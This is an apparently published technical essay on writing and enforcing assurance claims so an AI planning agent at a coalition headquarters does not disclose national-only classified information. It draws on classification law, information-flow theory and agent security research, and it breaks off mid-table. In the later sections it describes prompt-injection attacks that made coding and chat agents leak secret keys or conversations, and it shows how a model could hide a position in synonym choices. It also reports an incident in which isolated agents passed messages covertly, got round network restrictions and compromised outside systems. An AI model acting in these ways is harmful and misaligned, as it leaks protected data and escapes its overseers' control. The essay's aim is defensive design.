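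*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to make requirements more precise. Its example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting, and the agent moves the meeting but mentions the treatment in its email to colleagues. The researchers used steps adapted from STPA to write two requirements. Emails must contain only essential details of the event, with nothing private unless the user authorises it. The agent must also promptly tell the other attendees when it changes an event.

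They then rewrote both requirements as rules that software could check:

- Details of an event are private to people who are not attending it, anything derived from private information is at least as private, and no email may contain information that is private to its recipient.
- One email to every attendee must directly follow each change to an event.

R1 is much like the privacy rule, and R2 concerns the order of events, as the rule about emails does. If the headquarters adopted the provision on derived information, the instruction to round the cape by dawn would count as national-only. But an agent that reads national reports all day might then be able to send very little.

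Rewriting a requirement can also change its meaning. Here, the rewrite replaced "promptly" with "directly", which is easier to check. But it also dropped "only essential details", so an email full of unnecessary but harmless information about the meeting would satisfy the privacy rule. The officers who wrote R1 and R2 should read the final claims and confirm that nothing important is missing.

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2019) provides a useful checklist for wording a claim, which it defined as a true-or-false statement that sets limits on the value of a clearly defined property, and on the uncertainty about that value, for a stated duration and under stated conditions. The 2025 edition replaced it last December and changed some of its definitions. The template below covers the same points in more practical terms and adds the evidence and an owner. The figures are illustrative,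 and bold type marks wording that still needs a definition.

| Field | R1, first draft | R2, first draft |
|---|---|---|
| Event forbidden or required | No summary **discloses national-only information** unless an authorised officer has released that summary. | No unit carries out a tasking request **at or above the threshold** unless a named officer has approved **that request**. |
| Point of observation | The connection to the coalition network | The tasking system, just before it sends a request to a unit |
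| Operating envelope | Up to 200 text summaries a day, from listed sources, with a fixed model and fixed tools | Up to 60 requests a day, of listed types, with the same model and tools |
| Assumed adversary | Can plant text in incoming reports but has no account on the national network | The same |
| Permitted rate and confidence | At most one disclosure in 10,000 summaries, with 95% confidence | No unapproved request that the system has graded as serious; at most one serious request in 1,000 **graded too low**, with 95% confidence |
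| Evidence | Officers' review of trial summaries; attempts to send labelled text without a release | Attempts to send requests without approval; officers' own grading of trial requests |
| Expiry | After six months, or when the model, the tools or the coalition's membership changes | After six months, or when the model, the tools or the threshold changes |
| Owner | The headquarters' security officer | The chief of operations |

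What counts as a violation depends on where the system is observed. Suppose the agent writes a secret into a draft, and a guard, a device that checks each message between the two networks, blocks the draft. The draft would violate a claim about the model's output, but it does not violate this version of R1.

The adversary needs a separate field because agents act on what they read. An enemy who expects the headquarters to intercept a radio message can include an instruction in it, and a language model may treat that instruction as a command. A trial using only genuine reports would not show whether R1 holds against such an enemy.

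The risk owner has to agree to the permitted rate because it relaxes R1. Setting the confidence at 95% means roughly that a system worse than the limit would fail the test at least 95% of the time. The claim's owner, who need not be the risk owner, keeps the evidence up to date and acts if the claim fails.

Teams often leave such fields blank. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and found that many safety cases did not define what would be acceptable. Some argued that a system was no worse than a baseline without establishing whether anyone had assured the baseline. At most a tenth of the studies linked claims to monitoring after deployment.

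The words in bold would still cause arguments over cases like the ship summary and the serious action split into five small requests. Until the headquarters defines those words, two testers could examine the same 1,000 summaries and report different numbers of violations.

### Enforced and measured claims

The permitted rate for R2 has two parts, one for an enforced claim and one for a measured claim. An enforced claim should hold on every run because a mechanism prevents the forbidden event. For example, if the tasking system rejects every serious request that lacks a valid approval, the model can't get one through by writing persuasively. A measured claim holds only at a certain rate, which the team has to estimate from trials. Any claim that relies on a language model to recognise a secret is a measured claim.

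Doshi and colleagues argue that, wherever possible, an enforcement point should intercept each tool call and then block it, allow it, require a further step or ask a person. Many developers instead use a second AI model to screen what the agent does. This catches some problems but guarantees nothing, and a persistent attacker may need to succeed only once.

To test their rules, the researchers formally modelled the calendar agent's tools and messages in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Alloy's analyser can search every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. It quickly found leaks when the model had no rules, and none once the researchers added them. This result is encouraging, but it applies only to the model, as the researchers had not yet built the software that would intercept real tool calls.

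The proof also assumes that the labels are right, which is a common weakness of enforced claims. For R2, the equivalent of a label is the grade that marks a request as serious, so the team should write two claims:

- **Enforced:** The tasking system sends no request that it has graded as serious unless an officer has approved that exact request.
- **Measured:** The system gives a grade below the threshold to at most one serious request in 1,000.

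R1 divides in the same way. A guard can block all text labelled national-only, but it depends on the labels being correct, so the team has to measure how often national-only information reaches it unlabelled. In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022) recommend making such dependencies explicit. Each component's case states what the component guarantees and what it assumes about the others, and the manufacturer checks that every assumption has a matching guarantee.

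Adler and Klaes also show how hard it can be to supply such a guarantee. For the most demanding safety functions, industrial standards set a target of one failure per 10,000 to 100,000 uses. Typical machine-learning classifiers in 2022 got between one in ten and one in 1,000 cases wrong. The comparison is rough because the standards apply these targets to random hardware faults, not to software. The example system submits about 22,000 requests a year, so an error rate of one in 1,000 would mean about 22 wrong grades a year, and one in 10,000 about two. Today's models may well do better, but the headquarters would have to measure them on its own requests.

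Enforced claims need evidence too, because the mechanism may contain a bug, an administrator may switch it off, or the agent may find another route, such as emailing the unit directly. Testers should look for all of these. If they confirm even one way around the mechanism, the enforced claim is false, whereas a measured claim allows for some failures and can still be true after one.

### Deciding what counts as correct

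To measure a failure rate, testers need a standard for recognising failures, which they call an oracle. Arithmetic is the oracle for a calculator, but an open-ended plan may have no equivalent. If ten staff officers each planned how to resupply a battalion, they would probably produce ten different plans, several of them good.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, which Ulysse Richard and five colleagues published in August, gives an example of how grouping test cases by type can mislead testers. An agent proposes to move two units. One is a maintenance unit that would move between support areas. The other is protecting the main attack force and would leave an hour before the attack starts. Both moves would be grouped under "unit reassignment", so a tester might test only the maintenance unit's move.

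In another of their examples, an agent changes the priorities of several headquarters. It may have responded properly to new intelligence or misunderstood what the commander wanted. The new list of priorities could be identical in both cases, so a tester who sees only the list cannot tell which happened.

R1 and R2 can be tested without identifying the best plan. For R2, a program can check the trajectory to confirm that an approval came before each serious action, however the agent worded its plan. Richard and colleagues consider checks on the order of events especially useful when an agent's wording varies from run to run. These checks need an explicit list of events, so the headquarters would have to define "approved" and "sent" precisely enough for a program to find them in a log.

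It takes judgement to decide whether a request was serious enough to need human approval, or whether a summary revealed classified information. One practical approach is to have two officers grade every trial request separately before the agent sees it. If they often disagree, the definition of the threshold probably needs revising, and an error rate based on either officer's grades would be misleading.

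Another language model can judge thousands of trajectories cheaply, but Richard and colleagues cite several reasons for caution. In the first benchmark that compared such judges with experts, no judge did well on every type of task. Judges also changed their verdicts when researchers reworded the instructions without changing the meaning. In one study, altering an agent's written reasoning without changing its actions increased the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues conclude that model judges are better suited to exploration and sorting than to certification. A headquarters could reasonably use one to choose which summaries its officers should read first.

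### Why narrow claims survive

Richard and colleagues' main argument concerns which claims current testing can support. They collected 26 public documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, extracted 240 testing practices, and identified eight assumptions behind them. Five concern inputs, behaviour, connections, repeatability and current evidence. The other three are that the system's objective stays fixed, that a component's test results remain informative once it is part of a larger system, and that a person can supervise the whole system.

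Agents can weaken the link between test results and the claim they support. For example, a planning agent might carry its own earlier guesses from one watch to the next, and the officer who takes over might not be able to tell them from observations. The old test results may still be accurate, but they no longer support the claim, and nothing prompts a new test because the software has not changed.

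Richard and colleagues then worked out what testers would need to establish for their results to apply to the fielded system. This gave ten claims in three groups:

- **Specifying the system.** The agent has a limited role and setting. Testers can recognise a bad plan even when its final answer looks acceptable. Software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they happen.
- **Keeping track of change.** Testers can distinguish a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation. They can find its cause and judge whether it was justified. Corrections reach everything the agent relies on in time to matter.
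- **Combining agents.** Testers re-establish for the group what they know about each agent. They can observe the messages between agents, trace failures to their source, and detect abilities or goals that emerge only in the group.

The example system is a single agent, so the four claims about combining agents would apply only if the headquarters added more agents. The paper includes no claim about supervision because it leaves human factors to other research. This is a large omission for R2, which depends on an officer's judgement.

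The paper concludes that public evidence does not support broad claims about how such systems behave, but that narrower claims remain possible if the methods behind them mature. This seems right, because a narrow claim depends on fewer assumptions. The claim "The agent is safe for operational planning" depends on nearly all eight assumptions. "The tasking system sends no serious request without an approval" would still hold if the agent's memory filled with wrong guesses, although those guesses could affect the grading. Some evidence can come only from field use, so the paper recommends giving any remaining uncertainty an owner and defined conditions for expiry. The last two fields of the template follow this advice.

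The researchers ran no experiments. They inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods, and interviewed a dozen experts whom they chose through personal relationships. Classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems, and public documents rarely record the informal methods of experienced testers. Many of the remedies come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in command and control. The paper makes a good argument for writing narrow claims, but it does not show that anyone has yet established one for a military agent in use.

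### Types of claim

Lee and colleagues approach the problem from the other direction, by sorting the claims that people make in AI safety cases. Their taxonomy has three main types, each with two forms:

| Type | Form | Example for the planning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion-based | Absolute | The agent is acceptably safe for planning at this headquarters. |
| Assertion-based | Marginal | The agent discloses secrets no more often than the officers who used to write the summaries. |
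| Constraint-based | Fixed limits | The agent meets R1 when it summarises text reports from listed sources. |
| Constraint-based | Validated envelope | The agent meets R1 within its tested envelope, and hands over to an officer outside it. |
| Capability-based | Control-based | The agent cannot reach any unit except through the tasking system. |
| Capability-based | Intrinsic | The model refuses to put national-only information in a coalition summary. |

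Only two of the ten claims in Richard and colleagues' paper fit these types neatly. The claim about a limited role is constraint-based, and the claim about checking actions against rules is control-based. Most of the others concern what testers can find out about an agent, whereas the taxonomy covers what a team can assert about it in an assurance case. A team needs both kinds of claim. To support the marginal claim in the table, for example, testers would have to distinguish a real rise in disclosures from ordinary weekly variation.

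The most useful distinction in the taxonomy is between control-based and intrinsic claims, but it does not quite match the distinction between enforced and measured claims. Lee and colleagues count any filter outside the model as a control. If that filter is an AI model, it will miss some secrets, so the claim about it needs a permitted miss rate even though it is control-based.

Lee and colleagues also list deductive reasoning as the basis for both forms. This is doubtful for intrinsic claims, because nobody can yet deduce from a model's training that it will always refuse, the way an engineer can deduce from a network's design that an agent has no route to a unit. Lee and colleagues themselves call for adversarial tests of such behaviour. If a supplier writes that the agent "cannot" disclose national-only information, the team should ask what prevents it. If the answer is the model's training,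 "cannot" is too strong, and the supplier should replace it with a rate.

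## What does it mean to disclose classified information?

The first draft of R1 did not define "discloses national-only information". Banning only copied text would not cover the ship summary, while banning everything derived from national reports would leave the agent little to send. The headquarters needs a definition between the two, and it can draw on national classification rules and about fifty years of computer security research.

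### What the classification rules cover

The main American rules are in *Executive Order 13526, Classified National Security Information* (2009), from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification across the US government. The order covers "any knowledge that can be communicated", so information stays classified when it is reworded. Anyone who paraphrases or restates classified information, or generates it in a new form, must carry the source's markings forward to the new text. The federal regulation for contractors, eCFR's *§ 117.13 Classification*, contains the same rule.

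These duties fall on people, who must be identified in the new document and trained at least every two years. An American headquarters would therefore presumably need a named officer to take responsibility for the markings on all 200 of the agent's daily summaries.

An unauthorised disclosure does not declassify information, so a ship's classified position stays classified even after a newspaper prints it. eCFR requires contractors to keep protecting leaked information until the government formally tells them otherwise.

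In a March notice, ISOO (2026) confirmed that the order applies to AI systems. The notice prohibits staff from entering classified information into a system connected to anything not accredited to handle it. This rule covers the information staff give an agent, while R1 concerns the agent's outputs.

### Reading up, writing down and labels

Computer scientists began by controlling who could read and write each file. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) introduced a model known for two rules. A person or program may not read information above its own level ("no reading up") or write to a place below that level ("no writing down").

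The second, less obvious rule stops a cleared officer's software from copying a secret into a file that anyone can open. A hidden instruction in the software can cause such a leak even if the officer is honest. Text that an enemy plants in a report could make an AI agent leak secrets in the same way.

If the second rule were applied strictly, an agent that reads national-only reports could write nothing to the coalition network, which would satisfy R1 by ending the summaries. But the two rules alone do not restrict changes to the labels, so a system could mark every report as releasable before sending it without breaking either rule.

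Levels also can't express national caveats such as NOFORN. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, provided a more general structure. In a lattice, any two labels have a single least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. A military label can have three parts: a level, a set of compartments (extra permissions for particular sources or programmes), and a set of nations whose staff may read the text. The label of a text drawn from two sources is then:

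```
(level 1, compartments 1, nations 1) combined with
(level 2, compartments 2, nations 2)

  =  ( the higher level,
       compartments 1 ∪ compartments 2,
       nations 1 ∩ nations 2 )
```

The combined text takes every compartment from either source, but only the nations on both lists. In the example below, A is the headquarters' own nation, and B, C and D are its allies.

| Text | Level | Compartments | Nations that may read it |
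|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge survey | OFFICIAL | None | A, B, C, D |
| Drone report | SECRET | None | A, B |
| Informant's report | SECRET | Informants | A, C |
| Summary drawn from all three | SECRET | Informants | A |

The summary is national-only, although none of its sources was. The coalition network holds SECRET text that all four nations may read, and it has no compartments. The agent could send the bridge survey there by itself but not the drone report, because staff from C and D would see it.

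This calculation is often too strict. If the summary took only a date from the informant's report, the label would still exclude everyone but A. American rules require classified documents to show which portions are classified, so software can work out labels by paragraph and exclude fewer readers. But it is hard to tell which paragraphs affected a language model's answer, which is a problem for software that tracks labels in agents.

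Labels protect information only if the system acts on them. Australian Government rules now require staff to keep electronic material marked REL ("releasable to") on systems that enforce release controls.

### Noninterference

Another approach is to define disclosure by what the less cleared side can observe, regardless of the labels on the text. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) defined one group of users as not interfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. For any sequence of commands, the second group must see exactly what it would see if the first group's commands were deleted.

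For the agent, it is easier to compare inputs, as Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, do in their survey of how programs release secrets. Let *p* be everything the coalition may know, *s* the national-only reports, and *f(p, s)* the summary that the agent writes. Noninterference requires that, for every *p* and every pair of possible secrets *s* and *s′*:

```
f(p, s) = f(p, s′)
```

Changing the secret inputs must not change what the allies can see. A tester could take one day's reports, move the ship 100 kilometres south in the national-only report, and run the agent again. If the ship's deadline for rounding the cape changes from dawn to noon in the new summary, the summary depends on the secret. This test does not require searching for caveats or copied phrases, and it also catches omissions, such as an agent that stops mentioning a village whenever a secret report concerns it.

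Goguen and Meseguer thought the common practice of exempting a "trusted process" from the security policy was unnecessarily dangerous. They wanted designers to write a precise policy for that part of the system and verify it. A headquarters that simply trusted its agent to write SECRET information to a lower classification level would create the kind of exemption they objected to.

The equation needs one change for language models, which usually choose words partly at random. Two runs on identical reports can produce different summaries even if nothing has leaked, so the comparison has to be between probabilities. For every set *A* of possible summaries:

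```
| P(A given p, s) − P(A given p, s′) |  ≤  ε
```

If ε (epsilon) is zero, the secret has no effect on the probabilities. Sabelfeld and Sands describe approximate noninterference, which allows ε to be a small constant instead.

Even a small ε can add up over many recommendations. For example, the agent might recommend the coast road 50% of the time when the secret reports are quiet, and 52% of the time when they describe an ambush inland. An ally would learn almost nothing from a single recommendation. But after about 6,800 recommendations in the same situation, the ally could tell quiet from ambush with a 5% risk of error either way. If every summary contained a recommendation, collecting that many would take 34 days.

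### Why useful advice breaks the rule

Noninterference would prevent the agent from using national-only intelligence to help its allies at all. If the agent tells the coalition to avoid a road because an informant has reported a bomb there, its summary violates noninterference because it would have been different without the informant. An ally who sees nothing wrong with the road may conclude that the headquarters has a secret source nearby. Some ordinary programs violate noninterference too. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that when a password checker rejects a guess, it reveals that the guess was not the password.

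One way to limit such leaks is to measure them in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among eight equally likely routes carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits, the highest possible average for eight options. If the agent recommends one route 93% of the time and each of the other seven 1% of the time, the average falls to about 0.56 bits. But this average is misleading, because allies learn most on the rare day when the agent recommends a different route.

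Free text can carry far more hidden information than a list of routes. A sea area 1,000 kilometres on each side contains 100 million 100-metre squares, so identifying the square a ship is in takes 27 bits. A compromised model could encode the position in 27 choices between pairs of synonyms, and the summary would still read normally. This is a covert channel, a way of passing information through something that nobody intended for communication. Sandhu notes in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* that Bell and LaPadula's access controls cannot prevent such channels.

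A limit on the number of bits disclosed is still a poor substitute for deciding what content may be disclosed. Three bits about road conditions may do no harm, while a single bit could reveal whether the nation has an informant in an ally's headquarters.

### Who may release what

R1 already allows for useful advice, because an authorised officer can release national-only information. But the headquarters has to define a release precisely, or the exception could undo the rule. Sabelfeld and Sands sort release policies by what the system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when.

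In their example of a policy that covers only the first of these, a shop may log up to four digits of a customer's credit card number for each purchase. The policy doesn't specify who picks the digits, so an attacker can ask for different ones at each purchase and collect the whole number. Similarly, an ally could ask the headquarters about a different road every day. Each answer would reveal little, but after a few months the answers might show where the headquarters has informants.

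A release policy for the road advice might look like this:

| Decision | Policy |
|---|---|
| What | The name of the recommended road, without the reason or the source |
| Who | A named release officer, who reads the final text |
| To whom | Staff of the nations on the coalition network on that day |
| When | Within six hours of approval, and once only |
| Through which channel | The text of a summary that has passed through the release queue |

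The "what" can be made exact with a condition called delimited release. Let *r(p, s)* be the released item, in this case the name of the road:

```
If r(p, s) = r(p, s′), then f(p, s) = f(p, s′)
```

The secret may affect the summary only through the name of the road. If two different informants' reports would each lead the officer to release "take the coast road", allies must see the same summary in both cases. Adding "before 0600" in only one case would violate this requirement.

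Delimited release does not restrict who decides what to release. An enemy who planted text in a report might get the agent to propose a revealing release, and if an officer approved it without thinking, delimited release would still be satisfied. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a second condition, robust declassification, under which an attacker who can tamper with the system learns no more than one who can only watch it. The headquarters could come closer to meeting this condition by having an officer, not the agent, decide what each release contains.

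The officer also needs legal authority to release the information. Under Executive Order 13526, an agency may pass another agency's classified information to a foreign government if the originating agency consents, or if the law, the order and its directives, or the President's direction allows it. If the ship's position came from an intelligence agency's sensor, the headquarters' release officer might have to ask that agency first.

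When there is an imminent threat to life, an agency head or a designated official may authorise disclosure to people who would not normally be eligible. That official must disclose as little as possible to as few people as possible, and promptly report the disclosure to the originator. The headquarters should count these emergency disclosures as a form of release. Otherwise an officer who properly warns an allied patrol about an ambush would appear in the records as having violated R1.

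### When harmless facts combine

Some disclosures come from combining facts that are not sensitive by themselves. For example, three summaries might mention a fuel delivery to a village, cancelled leave for surgeons, and a drone moving away from the main road. Together, these facts suggest where an attack will start and roughly when.

Under Executive Order 13526, officials may classify a compilation (also called an aggregation) of individually unclassified items if it reveals an association or relationship that the separate items do not, and if that connection meets the usual standards for classification. ISOO still lists a 2017 notice clarifying the rule. In Britain, HM Government's *Guidance 1.5* includes aggregation among the matters for security advisers to consider.

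The methods described so far do not catch compilation. When information that all four nations may read is combined, the resulting label always allows all four to read the result. Noninterference does not help either if the agent used only releasable reports, because changing the national-only reports would not change the summaries. Goguen and Meseguer acknowledged that their approach did not address inference, in which someone works out unauthorised information from authorised information.

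The American rule is also difficult to apply to an agent. It covers items that are individually unclassified, whereas much of the material in coalition summaries will already be SECRET. R1 concerns whether a combination of releasable facts should be national-only, so the headquarters needs its own rule. In addition, only officials with specific authority can decide to classify something new. When someone without that authority produces information that seems to need classifying, the responsible agency has 30 days to decide, during which the agent would send 6,000 summaries.

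In practice, R1 can cover only the combinations that an official has listed in advance, so the agent could still reveal one that nobody had thought to list. The list would naturally go in the classification guide, which specifies which facts about a subject are classified and at what level. An entry might classify the place and date of a planned attack as national-only when combined, even if they appear in different summaries.

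### R1 in exact terms

The headquarters can now replace the undefined phrase. In the version below, a summary means the whole file, including its metadata.

**R1.** Every summary that crosses the connection to the coalition network meets three conditions:

1. **Content.** The summary does not express, in any words, a fact that the classification guide lists as national-only, unless a release covers that fact.
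2. **Influence.** With the releases and all other inputs held fixed, changing the national-only reports changes the probability of any set of possible summaries by at most 1 in 10,000.
3. **Combination.** Together with the summaries from the previous 30 days, the summary does not complete a combination that the guide lists as national-only, unless a release covers that combination.

A release is a record that an officer with authority over the information makes before the summary leaves the national network. It specifies the exact text, the recipients, the channel and when the permission expires.

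The first condition is necessary even with the second. If the agent takes the ship's position from a newspaper, changing the national-only report would not change the summary, but the position is still classified. The same applies if somebody has wrongly marked a national-only report as releasable.

The figure in the second condition matches the permitted rate in the first draft. It means roughly that the secret reports would affect at most one summary in 10,000. No practical number of trial runs could confirm such a small effect on free text, so the headquarters would have to rely on the system's design. For example, it could keep national-only reports away from the program that writes unreleased summaries. Without that separation, an officer would have to release all 200 summaries each day, which would take ten hours at three minutes each.

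| Channel | Does R1 cover it? | Basis or remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation and paraphrase | Yes | Condition 1 |
| Advice, choices and omissions that depend on a national-only report | Yes | Condition 2 |
| Synonyms, word order, layout and metadata | Yes | Condition 2 |
| Listed combinations of releasable facts | Yes, for 30 days | Condition 3 |
| Unlisted combinations, and deductions from what allies already know | No | Officials can add combinations to the guide as they find them. |
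| The number of summaries and the times at which they arrive | No | The headquarters could send a fixed number on a fixed schedule. |
| Tasking requests whose effects allies can see, such as a drone leaving | No | The headquarters needs a separate claim for these. |
| Officers' calls and emails, and other systems | No | Ordinary security rules apply. |
| Old summaries that a new coalition partner can read | No | The claim expires when the membership changes, and officers review the stored summaries before the partner gets access. |

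## How can an AI agent be kept within a classification boundary?

To meet the three conditions in R1, the headquarters needs checks outside the model. It can use separate networks and models, check access before the agent reads a report, track labels through the agent's work, put a guard at the exit, and require an officer to approve the release of what remains. Instructing the model to keep national-only information out of its summaries, or buying a model trained to do so, would probably make disclosures rarer, but neither can support a limit of 1 in 10,000 against an enemy who keeps trying.

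### Why the model cannot keep the secret by itself

A language model receives its instructions, the officer's request and every retrieved report as one stream of text, called its context. Anything in the context can affect anything the model writes. An instruction to protect informants is part of the same stream, so other text in the context can outweigh it.

Retrieved text, such as a radio message planted by an enemy, can also act as an instruction to an agent. Security engineers call this attack prompt injection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, analyses eleven real attacks on agents. In one, instructions hidden in a code file made the programming agent Claude Code read secret keys and put them into an internet address. The agent then ran "ping", a routine command that checks whether an address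 responds, and looking up the address sent the keys to the attacker. Claude Code's developers had required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but had mistakenly exempted ping.

Developers have tried marking retrieved text as data and training models to ignore commands inside the marks, and have built detectors for planted commands. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) reports that persistent attackers have got past both defences. Newer models resist many known attacks, and *APPA* excludes the popular AgentDojo benchmark from its tests partly because the best models already resist its planted commands without any defence. But AgentDojo dates from 2024, and an enemy would write new commands.

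A model can also leak sensitive information without a planted command. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, tested a prompt that other researchers had refined through repeated simulated attacks. It told the agent to verify the sender of any request for information and to get consent from the person concerned. Against the earlier attacks, the agent leaked 1.9–3.0% of the sensitive items. Shim and colleagues then gave it a shared page that mixed true and false statements about a man's health, and asked it to delete the errors. The agent deleted the false statements, which revealed that the others were true. It did not treat the task as a request for information, so it never asked for consent. Under this attack and two similar ones, the agent leaked 43.8–75.6% of the items.

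An ally could do the same to the example system by sending it six possible positions for a ship and asking it to strike out the wrong ones. Instructions and training can therefore support only a measured claim, and only for attacks like those the testers tried.

### Checks that can carry a claim

Computer scientists have had a way to contain untrusted programs since the early 1970s. A reference monitor is a check that allows or rejects each of a program's requests according to a fixed policy. It must have three properties: the system always invokes it, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough to verify. Each property makes a good claim for an assurance case:

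| Property | Claim for the example system | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always invoked | Every file bound for the coalition network passes through the check. | Network diagrams; attempts to send files by other routes | An update server connects to both networks. |
| Tamper-proof | Neither the agent nor its users can change the check or its policy. | Review of permissions; attempts to edit the policy from the agent's account | The agent can use an administrator's password. |
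| Small enough to verify | Reviewers have examined the whole check and shown that it follows the policy. | Code review; mathematical proof | The check asks a language model for its verdict. |

None of this evidence depends on how the model behaves, so the claims still hold if an attacker takes control of the model, the model makes a mistake, or the headquarters replaces it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that a second language model cannot do the same job, because reviewers have no exact specification to check it against and an attacker can write text that misleads it too.

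However, a small program can enforce only a policy that it can evaluate. It can confirm that a release exists for a particular text, but it cannot determine whether "round the cape by dawn" reveals a sensor. Much of the design work is turning R1's questions about meaning into checks that the program can run.

### Separate networks and separate models

The simplest approach is to keep national-only reports from the model that writes for allies. The headquarters could run two instances (running copies) of a model, each with its own context, memory and tools. The national instance would read everything and write only for national staff. The coalition instance would read only reports that all four nations may see, and write the daily summaries. If nothing passes between the two, changing a national-only report cannot change a summary, so condition 2 holds by design. Both instances can use the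 same commercial model as long as nobody has trained it on national-only reports.

In practice, something often does pass between them. During internal tests at OpenAI with some safeguards switched off, agents in runs that were meant to be isolated from one another found that they could leave messages for each other in a shared service for downloading software. The service could also make internet requests for the agents, which got them past the network restrictions. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker directed them. In the table's terms, OpenAI had a check on direct connections, but the system did not always invoke it.

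Shared memory creates a similar path. In another of the eleven attacks, a planted command wrote an instruction into the long-term memory of ChatGPT's Mac app, and the app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker. If the two instances at the headquarters shared a memory, a national-only fact saved on Monday could appear in a coalition summary on Thursday. The engineers should list everything that keeps a record of the national instance's work, including search indexes, caches and logs, and give the coalition instance its own version of each, built only from releasable material.

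A drawback of separation is that the coalition instance cannot warn allies about the bomb on the road, because it has no information about the bomb.

### Checks before the agent reads

An access check has to run before a report enters the agent's context, since afterwards the report can affect everything it writes. The check also has to account for who will read the output. An officer from nation A may be cleared for the informant's report, but an agent drafting a coalition summary for that officer should not receive it. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses its wide access on behalf of someone with less access.

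In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) give every agent, tool and document database a set of security attributes, and write policies about which paths between them are allowed. In one example, a guest in a smart home tries to make the owner's agent open the front door. This attack remained practical against a model trained to resist planted commands. Their system, SEAgent, blocked every attack in their tests, including some that planted text in the document database. But they assume that the tools are trustworthy, and that an agent exceeds its authority only when hostile text prompts it to. The OpenAI incident shows that the second assumption can fail.

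The search tool's messages need to be controlled as carefully as the reports. If the coalition instance receives a message that the tool withheld two results about a village, an ally who sees that message in a summary learns that the nation has secret reports about the village.

### Following labels through the agent's work

Some tasks need national and releasable reports together. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent from Microsoft that handles such tasks by tracking labels. A program outside the model labels each piece of data with who may read it and whether its source is trusted. When the model reads several pieces, the program applies their combined label to everything the model then writes. Before a tool runs, the program checks the labels to confirm that every recipient of a message is allowed to read all of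 its sources and that untrusted text does not influence an important action.

A simple tracker quickly becomes useless, because once the agent reads one drone report restricted to nations A and B, the tracker restricts everything the agent writes afterwards to A and B. FIDES avoids much of this by storing restricted text in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. A second model, which has no tools, can read the text and answer a question about it, and FIDES stores that answer in another variable.

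One coalition summary might pass through such an agent as follows, using the labels from the previous section:

| Step | What happens | Nations that may read the agent's context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An officer asks for a summary of the roads near a bridge. | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | The agent reads the bridge survey, which all four nations may see. | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | A search finds the drone report, restricted to A and B. The program stores it as `report_2` and shows the model only that name. | A, B, C, D |
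| 4 | The agent asks the second model whether `report_2` shows that the coast road is open. The program stores the reply as `answer_1`, also restricted to A and B. | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | The agent tries to send a summary containing the bridge's condition and `answer_1`. The program blocks it, because C and D may not read the answer. | A, B, C, D |
| 6 | The agent sends the bridge's condition alone and puts the answer in the queue for a release officer. | A, B, C, D |

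If the agent had read the drone report directly at step 3, the program would have blocked even the sentence about the bridge.

This guarantee is weaker than condition 2. It stops restricted data from flowing directly into a message, which Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy, but it does not stop the agent's choices from revealing that data. Suppose the agent has stored a releasable summary about the bridge, then looks at `answer_1` and sends the summary only if the road is open. No restricted text crosses the boundary, but allies could learn about the road from whether the summary arrives. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because full noninterference would in effect stop the agent from sending anything after it had read a secret.

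Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) offer a stronger guarantee in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*. They designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which labels also follow the choices a program makes. They proved a noninterference theorem for every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code. The proof is written in Lean, which lets a computer check every step. It also covers the software that calls the model, so the working system is less likely to differ from the proved design.

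A proof is useful here because label tracking is easy to get wrong. Garby and colleagues found leaks in CaMeL, a well-known earlier system. In a simplified version of one leak, a program starts with "ambush = yes", labelled as releasable, and changes the value to "no" if the secret report does not describe an ambush. If the report does describe one, the program skips that change. The tracker updates a value's label only when the program changes the value, so "yes" keeps its releasable label and the program can send it. CaMeL also retried failed attempts in a loop that its tracker did not cover. Each attempt could reveal one bit, so an attacker could extract a whole secret by forcing enough retries.

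Under the theorem, a secret can still affect whether a program finishes. Garby and colleagues prove that this can shift the output probabilities by at most the average probability of not finishing. A run that a check blocks counts as unfinished. If checks blocked 1% of the agent's runs, the theorem's bound on the shift would be 1%, a hundred times the limit in condition 2. Keeping secrets out of the coalition instance altogether would be a safer way to meet that condition.

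### What the tests found

Two more systems put checks around an ordinary agent. APPA, from Kravchenko and colleagues, concentrates on what the agent can do after a check blocks it. FlowSeal, from Shim and colleagues, intercepts every attempt to write or share data outside. The main results for all four systems are:

| System | Test | Successful attacks or leaks | Tasks completed | Main assumptions |
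|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | AgentDojo: 97 tasks in four simulated settings, 36 attacker goals, with GPT-4o | 0, against 152 for a basic agent without checks | 41–59%, depending on the setting, against 70–99% for the basic agent | Labels are correct; the attacker learns nothing from choices or timing |
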